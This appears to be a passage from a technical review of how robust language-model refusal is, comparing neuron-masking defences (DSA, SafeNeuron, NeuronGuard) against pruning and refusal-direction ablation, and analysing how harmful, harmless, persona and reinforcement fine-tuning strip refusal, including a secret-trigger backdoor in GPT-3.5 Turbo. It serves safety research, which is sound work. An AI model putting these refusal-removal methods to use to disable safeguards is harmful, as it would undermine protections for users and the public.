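In their strongest pruning test, Xie, Shi and colleagues re-ranked each trained model's neurons using SafeNeuron's two scores and removed about 3,700 of them. The table shows how many harmful answers Qwen2.5-7B gave to 313 StrongREJECT requests. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach to SafeNeuron. Their method, SN-Tune, strengthens the safety neurons themselves.

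| Training | Intact model | Neurons pruned | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 279 | 299 |
| SN-Tune | 16 | 273 | 296 |
| Preference training | 0 | 245 | 295 |
| SafeNeuron | 0 | 183 | 295 |
| DSA | 0 | 9 | 289 |

Strengthening the existing neurons gave almost no protection against pruning. Freezing them helped, but the benefit varied widely between models. Harmful answers fell from 255 with preference training alone to 56 with SafeNeuron in Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 22 to 20 in Llama-3.2-3B.

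Most of DSA's improvement did not require its full method. Xie, Shi and colleagues also trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B without disabling any neurons, one with only the mask and one with only the dropout. Each gave between 21 and 38 harmful answers after pruning. Ordinary refusal training therefore accounts for at least 241 of the 270 harmful answers that DSA prevented. It may have strengthened the refusal signal enough to survive the loss of some neurons, without creating another pathway.

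The comparison with earlier methods is also less exact than it seems. The figures for SN-Tune, preference training and SafeNeuron match those that Ying and colleagues copied from the original SafeNeuron study. Both newer studies found 279 harmful answers for the original Qwen2.5-7B, but for Gemma 7B one found 62 and the other 210. With Mask2Shield, Qwen2.5-7B still gave 35 harmful answers, and the count for each of the ten models tested ranged from 1 to 44.

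Gao and colleagues tested NeuronGuard on Llama-3.1-8B while fine-tuning it to classify film reviews. NeuronGuard reduced the success rate of a pruning attack from 89 to 4 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for SafeNeuron. With a fixed ranking, NeuronGuard reduced it only to 29 per cent, but this version also replaced the classifier with SafeNeuron's scores, so the difference may not be due to re-ranking alone. Varying how often re-ranking happens gives better evidence of its effect.

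| Steps between rankings | Attack success after pruning (%) | Task accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 88 | 2,628 |
| 200 | 4 | 93 | 829 |
| 400 | 10 | 93 | 673 |
| 800 | 26 | 93 | 619 |

Yet masking did not help without the rest of the method. Attack success was 71 per cent after refusal training with no masking, 78 per cent with masking but no divergence term, and 80 per cent when Gao and colleagues simply added the conflicting gradients. The effect of the divergence term is puzzling because the other two terms already train the masked and unmasked model to give the same refusal. If both terms succeed, the divergence should be close to zero.

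Refusal training alone left attack success at 12 per cent or less in the DSA experiment but at 71 per cent in the NeuronGuard one. The experiments used different models, pruning attacks and training methods. DSA changed all the MLP weights, while NeuronGuard used LoRA, trained the model on one stock refusal sentence and taught it another task at the same time.

### Repeated pruning and the costs of the defence

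An attacker can rank the neurons again after each round of pruning. In the DSA version of Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers rose from 9 to 38 after a second round, with 7,401 neurons removed in total, and to 39 after a third, with 10,191 removed. In a separate test, Xie, Shi and colleagues kept removing the most important neurons until refusal had weakened to a preset level. The original model reached that level after losing 183 neurons, and the DSA model after losing 8,004, almost exactly the number masked during its training. The model may therefore tolerate about as much damage as it was exposed to in training.

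Two attacks were adapted to NeuronGuard's design. Five rounds of pruning succeeded on 9 per cent of requests, and a search with a more flexible, nonlinear classifier succeeded on 5 per cent. Against the undefended model, these attacks succeeded on 83 and 75 per cent of requests, compared with 89 per cent for the ordinary pruning attack, so they were not stronger in general.

A low attack success rate after heavy pruning may also mean that the model has stopped working. When Ying and colleagues pruned a small Mask2Shield model in steps, it never gave harmful answers to more than 6 per cent of requests, but after they had removed 10 per cent of its neurons, a judge found every answer unusable. Xie, Shi and colleagues checked for this and found that, after the standard pruning test, their Qwen model still answered every harmless test prompt and lost only 1.4 points on ARC, a set of school science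 questions. This also makes it unlikely that the model had learned to refuse whenever it was damaged. Gao and colleagues do not report a comparable check for NeuronGuard.

DSA raised over-refusal on XSTest only from 4.0 to 4.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2 to 3.6 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. The size of the mask made a large difference:

| Neurons masked | Harmful answers after pruning (of 313) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | ARC score |
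|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 32.5 | 56.1 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 92.5 | 55.2 |
| 8,000 | 9 | 100 | 62.6 |
| 15,000 | 9 | 100 | 55.8 |
| 20,000 | 25 | 100 | 55.8 |

With 1,000 neurons masked, the model looked perfectly robust because it refused most requests of any kind. Xie, Shi and colleagues chose to mask 8,000 neurons after seeing these results, so their main figures are probably slightly too favourable. The harm from Mask2Shield was clearer in Gemma 7B, where accuracy on school mathematics fell from 33.2 to 26.5 per cent.

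NeuronGuard lowered accuracy on the film reviews by one percentage point in Llama. On school mathematics, it lowered accuracy by three points in Llama and seven in Qwen2.5-7B. Gao and colleagues did not report over-refusal. This is a serious gap because their loss rewards refusing harmful requests and doing the chosen task, but does not directly penalize refusing other harmless requests.

### NeuronGuard's theorem

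Gao and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, NeuronGuard lowers an upper bound on attack success. Suppose a layer has s safety neurons, an attacker can exploit each one independently with probability α, and masking puts a share ρ of them out of reach. The probability that the attacker exploits at least one is

without masking: 1 − (1 − α)^s

with masking: 1 − (1 − α)^((1 − ρ)s)

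With 20 neurons and α = 0.1, the first probability is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. If masking puts half of them out of reach, the second is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. Masking also changes the model's predictions, so the theorem requires the average divergence η between the masked and normal model to be small compared with this gap:

√(2η) ≤ 0.88 − 0.65

So η can be at most about 0.026. A lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower success rate, but the assumptions have more serious problems.

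In the proof, a masked neuron always outputs zero, so an attacker cannot interfere with it. But NeuronGuard masks neurons only during training and releases the model with all of them active. The attacker can then reach all 20 neurons, so both probabilities are 0.88 and the gap is zero. In that case, the theorem's condition holds only if masking does not change the model's predictions.

The gap also depends on the neurons failing independently. If the 20 neurons always fail or hold together, the probability of exploiting at least one is 0.1 whether the attacker can reach 20 of them or 10, so masking doesn't help. Real safety neurons can weaken together. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a single run of harmful fine-tuning reduced activation in 43.7 to 55.2 per cent of the safety-associated neurons of five models. Fine-tuning is a different attack from pruning, but a common cause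 like this limits how much extra backups can help.

The formula assumes that an attacker needs to exploit only one neuron, which makes every safety neuron a weak point, like the three that Kazemi and colleagues found in Qwen3 14B. Under this assumption, increasing the number of safety neurons from 20 to 40 raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.88 to 0.99, so spreading refusal more widely would make the model less safe. The theorem does not describe a model with backups, so it cannot explain why NeuronGuard works in experiments.

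### Many neurons that share a direction

Removing the refusal direction from DSA's Qwen2.5-7B produced 289 harmful answers out of 313, barely fewer than the 299 from the original model. Removing 3,700 neurons from the DSA model produced only 9. Most likely, its many refusal neurons still write along one direction, or pass their signal through it, so removing that direction disables them together. This shared dependence is much closer to redundancy than to degeneracy.

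DSA's dropout favours many small contributions to one total, and these can all lie along a single direction. Nothing in DSA's training rewards a neuron for using a different one. NeuronGuard may make a single direction even more likely by training on one stock refusal sentence, if Labunets is right that repeated openings concentrate refusal. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report what happens to their trained models when someone removes the refusal direction.

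The results were more encouraging on Llama-3.2-3B, where DSA reduced harmful answers after removal of the refusal direction from 133 to 17, compared with 55 for preference training and 113 for SafeNeuron. Some of the DSA-trained model's refusal may no longer depend on that direction. But the attack was much weaker against the original Llama than against the original Qwen, so this was an easier test for DSA.

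Refusal can also involve many neurons without having any backups. Yang, Sondej and colleagues found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that ordinary preference training against toxic text already shifts activations across all MLP neurons. The neurons that promote toxic text accounted for only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the training's effect in four models. Yet the preference-trained Qwen2.5-7B in the pruning test gave 245 harmful answers after losing its 3,700 top-ranked neurons.

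Training refusal to survive the loss of directions may protect it against the loss of neurons better than the reverse. Fail-closed training removed only directions, yet Coalson and Hong found that it also made refusal harder to remove by pruning. The experiments used different models and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive. A plausible explanation is that a model that loses a direction has to use a different one or a computation that no single direction captures, whereas a model that loses some neurons can use others that write along the same direction.

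## What fine-tuning does to refusal

Unlike ablation and pruning, fine-tuning can weaken a spare refusal pathway along with the main one, or teach the model to comply in a way that overrides both. Which of these happens determines how well spare pathways preserve refusal.

### The first experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter through OpenAI's tuning service. They trained the models separately on explicitly harmful answers, on harmless conversations in which the model plays a fully obedient persona, and on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of ordinary requests with helpful answers. A judge model rated answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst score before and after fine-tuning.

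| Training data | Amount | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 10 examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| Harmful answers | 100 examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| Obedient persona | 10 examples | 0.0 → 87.3 | 0.0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca | One pass | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly | One pass | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and, in Llama, took five weight updates. The persona tests used the persona's instructions both before and after training, so the zeros before training show that the instructions alone did not bypass refusal.

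Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusal in every case, though less than harmful data did. Refusal fell more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for requests in other categories. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusal further, but extra passes through the data did not always do so.

### Newer models

Refusal in later models has been no harder to remove. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They mixed 100 harmful examples into a larger harmless set, at an average cost of $50 per run, and scored the models' answers from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1. Training on plain harmful examples raised GPT-4o's score to about 0.35. Adding jailbreak wording to the examples raised nearly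 every model's score close to 1 when the test requests used the same wording. Three of the four OpenAI models compared on MMLU scored about the same there as before fine-tuning. In tests on open models, as few as ten harmful examples removed almost all refusal.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusal without harmful example answers. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on a single prompt, with no target answer, and rewarded the model's own answers when they complied. Microsoft (2026) reports that this removed refusal from 15 open models, including GPT-OSS 20B. That model had kept refusing after researchers ablated the refusal direction measured at the end of the request, so its resistance to this standard ablation did not extend to further training.

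In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training, then fine-tuned both copies and the original model on harmless Alpaca examples. Each table cell gives the attack success rate followed by the MMLU score, both in per cent.

| Version | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
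|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2 / 68.6 | 75.4 / 55.0 | 2.4 / 68.2 | 71.2 / 28.0 | 44.8 / 65.3 |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0.0 / 66.5 | 85.7 / 52.5 | 24.5 / 67.5 | 74.8 / 30.6 | 58.8 / 64.5 |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0.0 / 63.1 | 59.6 / 47.2 | 11.0 / 65.3 | 67.6 / 27.6 | 31.2 / 63.2 |

Extra safety training brought attack success to zero before fine-tuning but gave little protection afterwards. Guo and colleagues stress that safety collapsed while general ability suffered only mildly, but Llama's ability suffered more than that suggests. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the original model's MMLU score by nearly 14 points, and after 5,000 examples it scored little better than guessing. These were rough updates, and LoRA training on the same 100 examples did not weaken the original model's refusal. Qwen2.5 7B fits their description better, since it lost less than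 5 points on MMLU while attack success rose from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent.

LoRA does not reliably preserve refusal better than full fine-tuning. In the 2023 experiments on Llama-2, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 25.2 per cent with LoRA and 16.1 per cent with full fine-tuning.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can therefore still remove refusal with few resources. It is less clear how easily refusal can be removed from hosted models. Murphy and colleagues tested models that have since been superseded, so their results do not establish how well today's tuning services screen data. OpenAI has also decided to close its tuning service, so fewer people will be able to try to remove refusal this way.

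### Three accounts of the loss

Fine-tuning might erase the refusal signal, so that the model no longer internally distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. It might instead leave that recognition in place but stop it from affecting the answer. Or it might build a new route to compliance that bypasses an intact refusal mechanism. Researchers can distinguish these cases with measurements inside the model, but not from refusal rates.

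| Account | What to measure before and after | Expected result | Prediction for several pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | How well probes separate harmful from harmless requests | Even a newly trained probe fails | Refusal lasts until training has weakened every pathway |
| Disconnected | The same separation at the end of the request and just before the answer | It falls only just before the answer | Pathways that share a last step fail together |
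| Bypassed | Separate signals for refusal and compliance | The refusal signal stays and the compliance signal grows | One strong compliance signal can override all of them |

### Recognition of harm survives

The largest set of measurements comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of these versions.

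Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained probes on each model to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions. A new probe would show only that the information exists somewhere, while a frozen one tests whether it is still where the original model kept it. They measured the separation between the two kinds of request as

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / spread of the scores

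and divided the result by its value in the original model. A ratio of 1 means that nothing has changed. The table gives median ratios at the last token of the request and at the last template token, just before the answer.

| Measure | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal kept | Before answer, refusal weakened | Before answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
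| New probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Original difference of averages | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Frozen probe, unfamiliar sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Even in a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests, recognition of harm was intact at the end of the request. This rules out the simplest form of erasure, in which the model loses the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. On requests from sources the probes were not trained on, the two kinds were somewhat harder to separate at this position, but the loss was much smaller than just before the answer. Cao and colleagues cite similar findings after fine-tuning on harmful answers, so recognition probably doesn't survive only when the fine-tuning data is harmless.

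The drop just before the answer closely tracked refusal behaviour. Within each model, every version with weakened refusal had a lower ratio than every version that kept it. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average harmless request and 1 is its average harmful request, the requests a fine-tuned model refused scored 0.62 at this position, and those it answered scored 0.39. At the end of the request, the ones it answered still scored 0.95.

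The results for request length show that fine-tuning disturbs this position in general, but length tracked refusal much less closely. The median ratio fell early, reaching 0.50 after 25 of 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45. By then, compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. A weakening signal that has to cross a threshold before behaviour changes would produce this pattern.

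These results favour disconnection, with two reservations. A probe can detect information that the model does not use, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Activations just before the answer also partly reflect the answer the model is about to give, so a probe there would register a change of decision whatever its cause.

### A refusal signal that shrinks or turns

Fine-tuning can shrink the refusal signal or rotate it, and the two changes can look the same when measured along the original refusal direction. Suppose the difference between average harmful and harmless activations is (4, 0) before fine-tuning. If it becomes (2, 0), the signal has halved. If it becomes (2, 3.46), its length is still 4, but it has turned by 60 degrees. The component along the old direction is 2 in both cases. Telling them apart requires recomputing the direction, whose cosine similarity with the old one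 is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) separates these possibilities for a whole cone of refusal directions. It measures how strongly harmful prompts activate the original cone and how far a newly estimated cone has rotated away from it. It also measures how much of the change driven by the new task falls inside the cone, where a harmless task should cause little change.

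Fine-tuning can both turn the refusal direction and erase part of the signal. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recomputed the direction during ordinary instruction training of three models and found that it turned in all of them, most sharply early in training. Cao and colleagues found that a new probe recovered part of the separation that the frozen probe had lost, raising the ratio from 0.38 to 0.67. The rest was a loss that a new linear probe could not recover. Turning alone can make the signal useless if the components that produce refusal still read along the old direction.

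When researchers test a fine-tuned model for backup refusal pathways, ablating the original refusal direction may have little effect simply because fine-tuning has moved the direction.

### A compliance signal that overrides refusal

Guo and colleagues followed refusal and compliance separately. At each layer, just before the answer, they converted the residual stream into scores for possible next tokens, as the model itself does after its last layer. They then calculated

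margin = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any compliance token

In the safety-trained Llama, the refusal score for harmful prompts overtook the compliance score near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal score never overtook it. The researchers conclude that the refusal signal survives fine-tuning but is no longer stronger than the compliance signal.

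This is some evidence for a bypass. But the scores come only from harmful prompts, and without harmless prompts for comparison we can't tell whether the surviving score is a response to harm. Words such as "I" could score fairly well before any answer, even to a harmless prompt.

Their causal test is weak evidence for where the failure occurs. They copied activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original margin came back. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9 per cent, and they concluded that the failure is in that layer. But after the final layer the model only rescales the activation and converts it into token scores, so copying it would restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage had occurred.

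They also measured how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in the weights. In one MLP matrix in the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2 times after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2 times for a science quiz. But the measure uses squared gradients, and gradients grow as refusals become less likely. The 80-fold rise in the earlier masking example becomes 6,400-fold when squared. Some of the increase is therefore a result of lost refusals rather than their cause, though this does not explain why it occurred only in the last layers.

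A bypass cannot be the whole story either. If fine-tuning added the same push towards compliance, c, to every prompt, the difference between harmful and harmless activations would not change:

(harmful + c) − (harmless + c) = harmful − harmless

But Cao and colleagues found that scores for harmful requests drifted towards the harmless side, while scores for harmless requests did not move. Where refusal had weakened, the gap between the two average scores fell to about half. Fine-tuning had therefore changed something specific to harmful requests, even if it had also added something else.

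Fine-tuning on suitable data can teach a model an exception that bypasses refusal while leaving its ability to refuse almost intact. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples containing a secret trigger and 100 refusals without it. The resulting model gave the worst-rated answers to 4.2 per cent of plain harmful requests and to 63.3 per cent of those with the trigger.

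### Freezing the parts behind refusal

If fine-tuning removes refusal by changing particular weights, holding those weights fixed should preserve it. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) first looked for weights that matter for refusal and little else. They scored each weight much as DSA scores neurons, but counted decreases in the loss as well as increases. They did this separately for refusals and ordinary answers, then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Removing these weights, under 3 per cent of the total in Llama-2 7B, raised attack success from zero to over 90 per cent and left general ability mostly intact. Removing the top weights for refusal without excluding those that also ranked high for ordinary answers severely damaged general ability, so the two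 functions share many weights.

Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca examples with its top-ranked safety weights frozen. The table gives attack success in per cent.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 9.6% | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 28.8% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.1% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.3% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most refusal, even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. A possible explanation, drawn from earlier work, is that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways around the original safety mechanism.

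The experiment is consistent with that idea but doesn't prove it. A frozen neuron still computes the same function, but its input comes from earlier parts of the model that training may have changed. Suppose a neuron outputs twice the harm signal it receives. If that signal falls from 3 to 0.5, the neuron's output falls from 6 to 1 even though its weight hasn't changed. In that case, the mechanism would have lost its input, and there would be no new route around it. Distinguishing these explanations would require recording the frozen neurons' activations after fine-tuning, or restoring their old values and checking whether refusal returns.

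Li and Kim (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They propose that safety training teaches a model little more than a choice between answering and refusing, along with a few stock ways to refuse. Having several ways to phrase a refusal does not mean the model has redundant pathways for refusing. If the hypothesis is right, a small part of the model should be enough to produce the behaviour.

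One study classified neurons and channels by how pruning them affected safety and general ability. In Llama-2 7B, 1.3 per cent of the units served only safety, and removing them raised average attack success from 10 to 66 per cent. About 70 per cent served both functions. After fine-tuning on Dolly, more than half of the safety-only units had come to serve both, and some of the mixed units served only general ability. The study also labels some units "redundant", meaning that removing them affects neither function, not that they act as backups.

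Li and Kim next froze the safety-only units along with some or all of the mixed units. Each cell gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that received the worst rating.

| Model and data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety units and 6% mixed units frozen | Safety units and all mixed units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, Dolly | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
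| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

Freezing units clearly made Llama-2 safer. The frozen models trained for twice as long, so they were not safer merely because they had learned less. The benefit was smaller in Llama 3, but the researchers froze units only in its first 12 blocks.

The conflict with Wei and colleagues is mostly one of degree. Their unprotected model reached 94 per cent attack success, measured by a phrase search, while the unprotected model here reached 16 to 19 per cent by a judge's strictest rating. Freezing also cut their figure by more than half when training used only ten examples. Freezing seems to slow the loss of refusal under light fine-tuning but fail under heavier fine-tuning. Protecting all the mixed units in Llama-2 also means freezing over 70 per cent of the model, which fits poorly with the claim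 that a few parts are enough.

### What several pathways would change

The evidence suggests that a fine-tuned model still recognizes harm, but the signal that turns this recognition into refusal weakens and changes direction. A stronger tendency to comply may also override what is left of that signal. These processes would affect a model with several refusal pathways in different ways.

Take a model with three refusal pathways that each add 3 to a refusal score R. It also has a compliance score C of 2, and complies with probability

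P(comply) = 1 / (1 + e^(R − C))

Someone using ablation has to remove all three pathways, because any one left intact outweighs compliance by 3 to 2. Fine-tuning can leave the pathways intact and instead raise the compliance score C from 2 to 10, which exceeds the combined refusal score of 9. With only one pathway, raising C to 4 would have been enough. The two extra pathways therefore quadruple the required increase in C, from 2 to 8, but the attacker still only has to raise C and doesn't need to find the pathways.

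The training gradient against refusal is also larger when refusal is stronger. The gradient on C is 1 − P(comply), which starts at 0.73 with one pathway and 0.999 with three.

Erasure can also shrink all three pathways at once, spares included, because every pathway that contributes to R receives a gradient from the same loss. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports widespread weakening of safety neurons, which suggests that such simultaneous damage is common.

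Disconnection leaves the most room for improvement, because if the model still recognises harmful requests, a developer could try to connect that recognition to refusal by separate routes with no shared last step. Fail-closed training may partly achieve this. Coalson and Hong found that, in the finished models, seven or eight of the ten directions were still significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, even though later rounds had kept changing the weights. However, those rounds rewarded refusal, and persisting through training that favours a behaviour is much easier than persisting through training that opposes it.

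### Why harmless data erodes refusal

There is no obvious reason why fine-tuning on harmless data should affect refusal. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana et al., 2024) compared models before and after safety training, in small artificial tasks and in Llama. Safety training added a small change, ΔW, to the MLP weights that acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones. The output of ΔW was mostly in directions that the old weights did not use. Scaling ΔW up strengthened refusal, and scaling it down weakened refusal.

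The experiments concerned jailbreaks, which succeed because their activations resemble those of safe requests and so fail to trigger ΔW. But they raise a puzzle about later training. For an input x, the layer computes (W + ΔW)x, and the gradient for ΔW is

gradient = g xᵀ

where g is the gradient at the layer's output. Let the first entry of x describe the task and the second the amount of harm. A harmful request might give (5, 3) and a harmless one (5, 0). Each column of the gradient is g multiplied by one entry of x, so for the harmless request the column that reads harm is exactly zero. Training on harmless requests would never change the weights that respond only to harm.

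Since harmless data erodes refusal, the damage must come largely through parts of the model that harmful and harmless requests both use. Li and Kim's finding that a large share of units are mixed fits this explanation. The location of the damage also fits, because it occurs just before the answer, where every fine-tuning example trains the model to produce the answer's first word. Earlier work on shallow alignment by Qi, Panda and colleagues linked harmless fine-tuning to disruption at the start of answers.

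Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, but whether it does depends largely on the kind of data. Cao and colleagues used three sets of general instructions, including one about programming, and two sets of narrow tasks, school mathematics and medical exam questions. In the seven models that were not mixtures of experts, LoRA training on general instructions weakened refusal in 54 of 63 runs. Training on narrow tasks weakened it in 3 of 42, all of them mathematics runs on OLMo 2 13B. Few harmful requests look like mathematics word problems, but a request for instructions on robbing a bank has the same form as many requests in Alpaca, so a model that learns to answer that form directly may also answer the harmful request.

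How closely examples resemble harmful data may also matter within a single dataset. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that selected harmless examples with activations or gradients similar to those of harmful ones and found that they degraded safety. Guo and colleagues did the reverse, training the original Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. Attack success reached 52.7 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for 100 random examples. A second way of ranking conflict gave 66.7 per cent, and for the version with the most safety training, the examples it ranked safest did more damage than random ones. On this evidence, filtering can reduce the harm but will not prevent it.

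*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also lists an "elasticity" effect among the proposed causes, in which a model reverts towards its pretrained behaviour when anything disturbs its safety training, because it has had far more pretraining. This would explain why harmless data can weaken refusal, but not why training on school mathematics usually doesn't.

### How quickly refusal returns

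Developers can mix refusals into the fine-tuning data or add them afterwards. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested the first approach on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones reduced the share of worst-rated answers from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. Adding ten safety examples to the ten persona examples reduced it from 87.3 to 13.0 per cent. With Alpaca, 250 safety examples reduced it from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, and 1,000 did no better. None of these models was as safe as the original.

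Repairing the model after fine-tuning worked better in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. General ability mostly held up, though one Llama version fell 10.6 points on one reading test. But the ability tests used multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, which would not show whether a model had begun to refuse ordinary requests.

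They take the speed of recovery as a sign that the internal representations had survived. That is plausible given the probe results, but the case would be stronger with a control that gives the same ten examples to a comparable model that had never learned to refuse. If that model also stopped complying, quick recovery would only show that refusal is easy to teach.

Their other evidence has a similar gap. Without any retraining, starting each answer with an apology cut attack success from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the Llama model trained on 10,000 extra safety examples. But base Llama-2, which has had no safety training, responds to an apology in much the same way, so the result need not depend on anything left by safety training.

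Fast repair helps a company that has accidentally weakened its own model, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who has no reason to train the model on refusals. It may also leave backup pathways damaged. Once the main pathway produces refusals again, the loss on further refusals is close to zero, so little gradient remains to rebuild the backups. A developer who had trained a model to have several refusal pathways would need to repeat the ablation tests after repairing it, because the refusal rate could be normal even if only one pathway had recovered.

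## Testing whether several pathways outlast harmful fine-tuning

The direct test is to fine-tune two matched models on harmful answers, one trained to have several refusal pathways and the other with only one, and compare how long each keeps refusing. Nobody appears to have published that experiment. Coalson and Hong attacked their fail-closed models with jailbreaks, ablation, pruning and supplied openings, but did not fine-tune them to remove refusal. Xie and colleagues, who developed DSA, tested pruning and ablation of the refusal direction.

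Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on harmless tasks, with NeuronGuard running. After ten passes through 2,000 examples, the jailbreaks they tried on Llama succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. But NeuronGuard's loss rewarded refusal throughout, and an attacker who downloads the finished model would leave that loss out. In many training steps, the gradient for classifying film reviews pointed against the gradient for safety. Even a narrow, harmless task can therefore work against refusal, although this doesn't establish that the models would have stopped refusing if NeuronGuard had been absent.

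### Why surviving ablation may not be enough

A simple calculation shows how a model could resist ablation and still lose refusal quickly under fine-tuning. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose each pathway has a strength, each training step lowers every pathway that receives gradient by 0.1, and refusal fails when the strength reaches zero. Then

steps to failure = total strength / (0.1 × number of pathways receiving gradient)

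| Design | Total strength | Lost per step | Pathways to ablate | Steps to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pathway of strength 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 40 |
| Five of strength 0.8, added together | 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Five of strength 4, added together | 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 40 |
| Five of strength 4, only the strongest active | 20 | 0.1 | 5 | 200 |

Five weak refusal pathways look much safer than one strong pathway under ablation, because the attacker has to find all five. Under fine-tuning, they last only a fifth as long as the strong pathway, which lasts 40 steps. Making each of the five as strong as that single pathway only brings the model back to 40 steps, because training weakens all five at once.

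The last design does better because an inactive pathway has no effect on the output, so it receives no gradient. When the active pathway falls below the others, another takes over, so the five weaken in turn. A real model is unlikely to switch so cleanly. If each inactive pathway lost a tenth as much per step as the active one, refusal would last 143 steps, and if each lost half as much, it would last 67.

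The choice of optimiser could remove even more of this advantage. Plain gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, so a nearly inactive pathway hardly moves. Adam, which most people use to train language models, divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of its size:

change in weight ≈ −learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

The fraction is 1 whether the gradient is always 1 or always 0.001, so a small gradient that keeps the same sign can produce a full-sized change. Inactive backups would be protected from Adam's updates only if their gradients were exactly zero or kept changing sign.

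All four designs also assume that the pathways share nothing. Suppose instead that they all read a harm signal from the same early layers and all write to the same output. Give each shared part a strength of 4, and let it lose 0.1 per step. Refusal now lasts only as long as the first thing to fail:

steps to failure = smallest of (early layers, pathways, output)

The design that lasted 200 steps now lasts 40, the same as a single pathway, and adding pathways makes no difference. Of the two shared parts, the output looks like the greater risk, because Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models still recognised harm at the end of the request, while the signal just before the answer had weakened.

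Fail-closed models don't clearly fit any one row of the table. In Llama 3 8B, the five directions that were active on harmful prompts resemble pathways added together. The five that were barely active could be inactive backups or could play no part in refusal. Coalson and Hong's measurements don't distinguish these possibilities.

### Defences built against fine-tuning

More pathways may give an attacker more to remove. Most defences designed for fine-tuning try to make each training step remove less. Booster, a method from 2025, adds a penalty during safety training for how much a single harmful step would help an attacker. If L is the loss on harmful answers, θ the weights, g the gradient of L and α the length of the step, the penalty is

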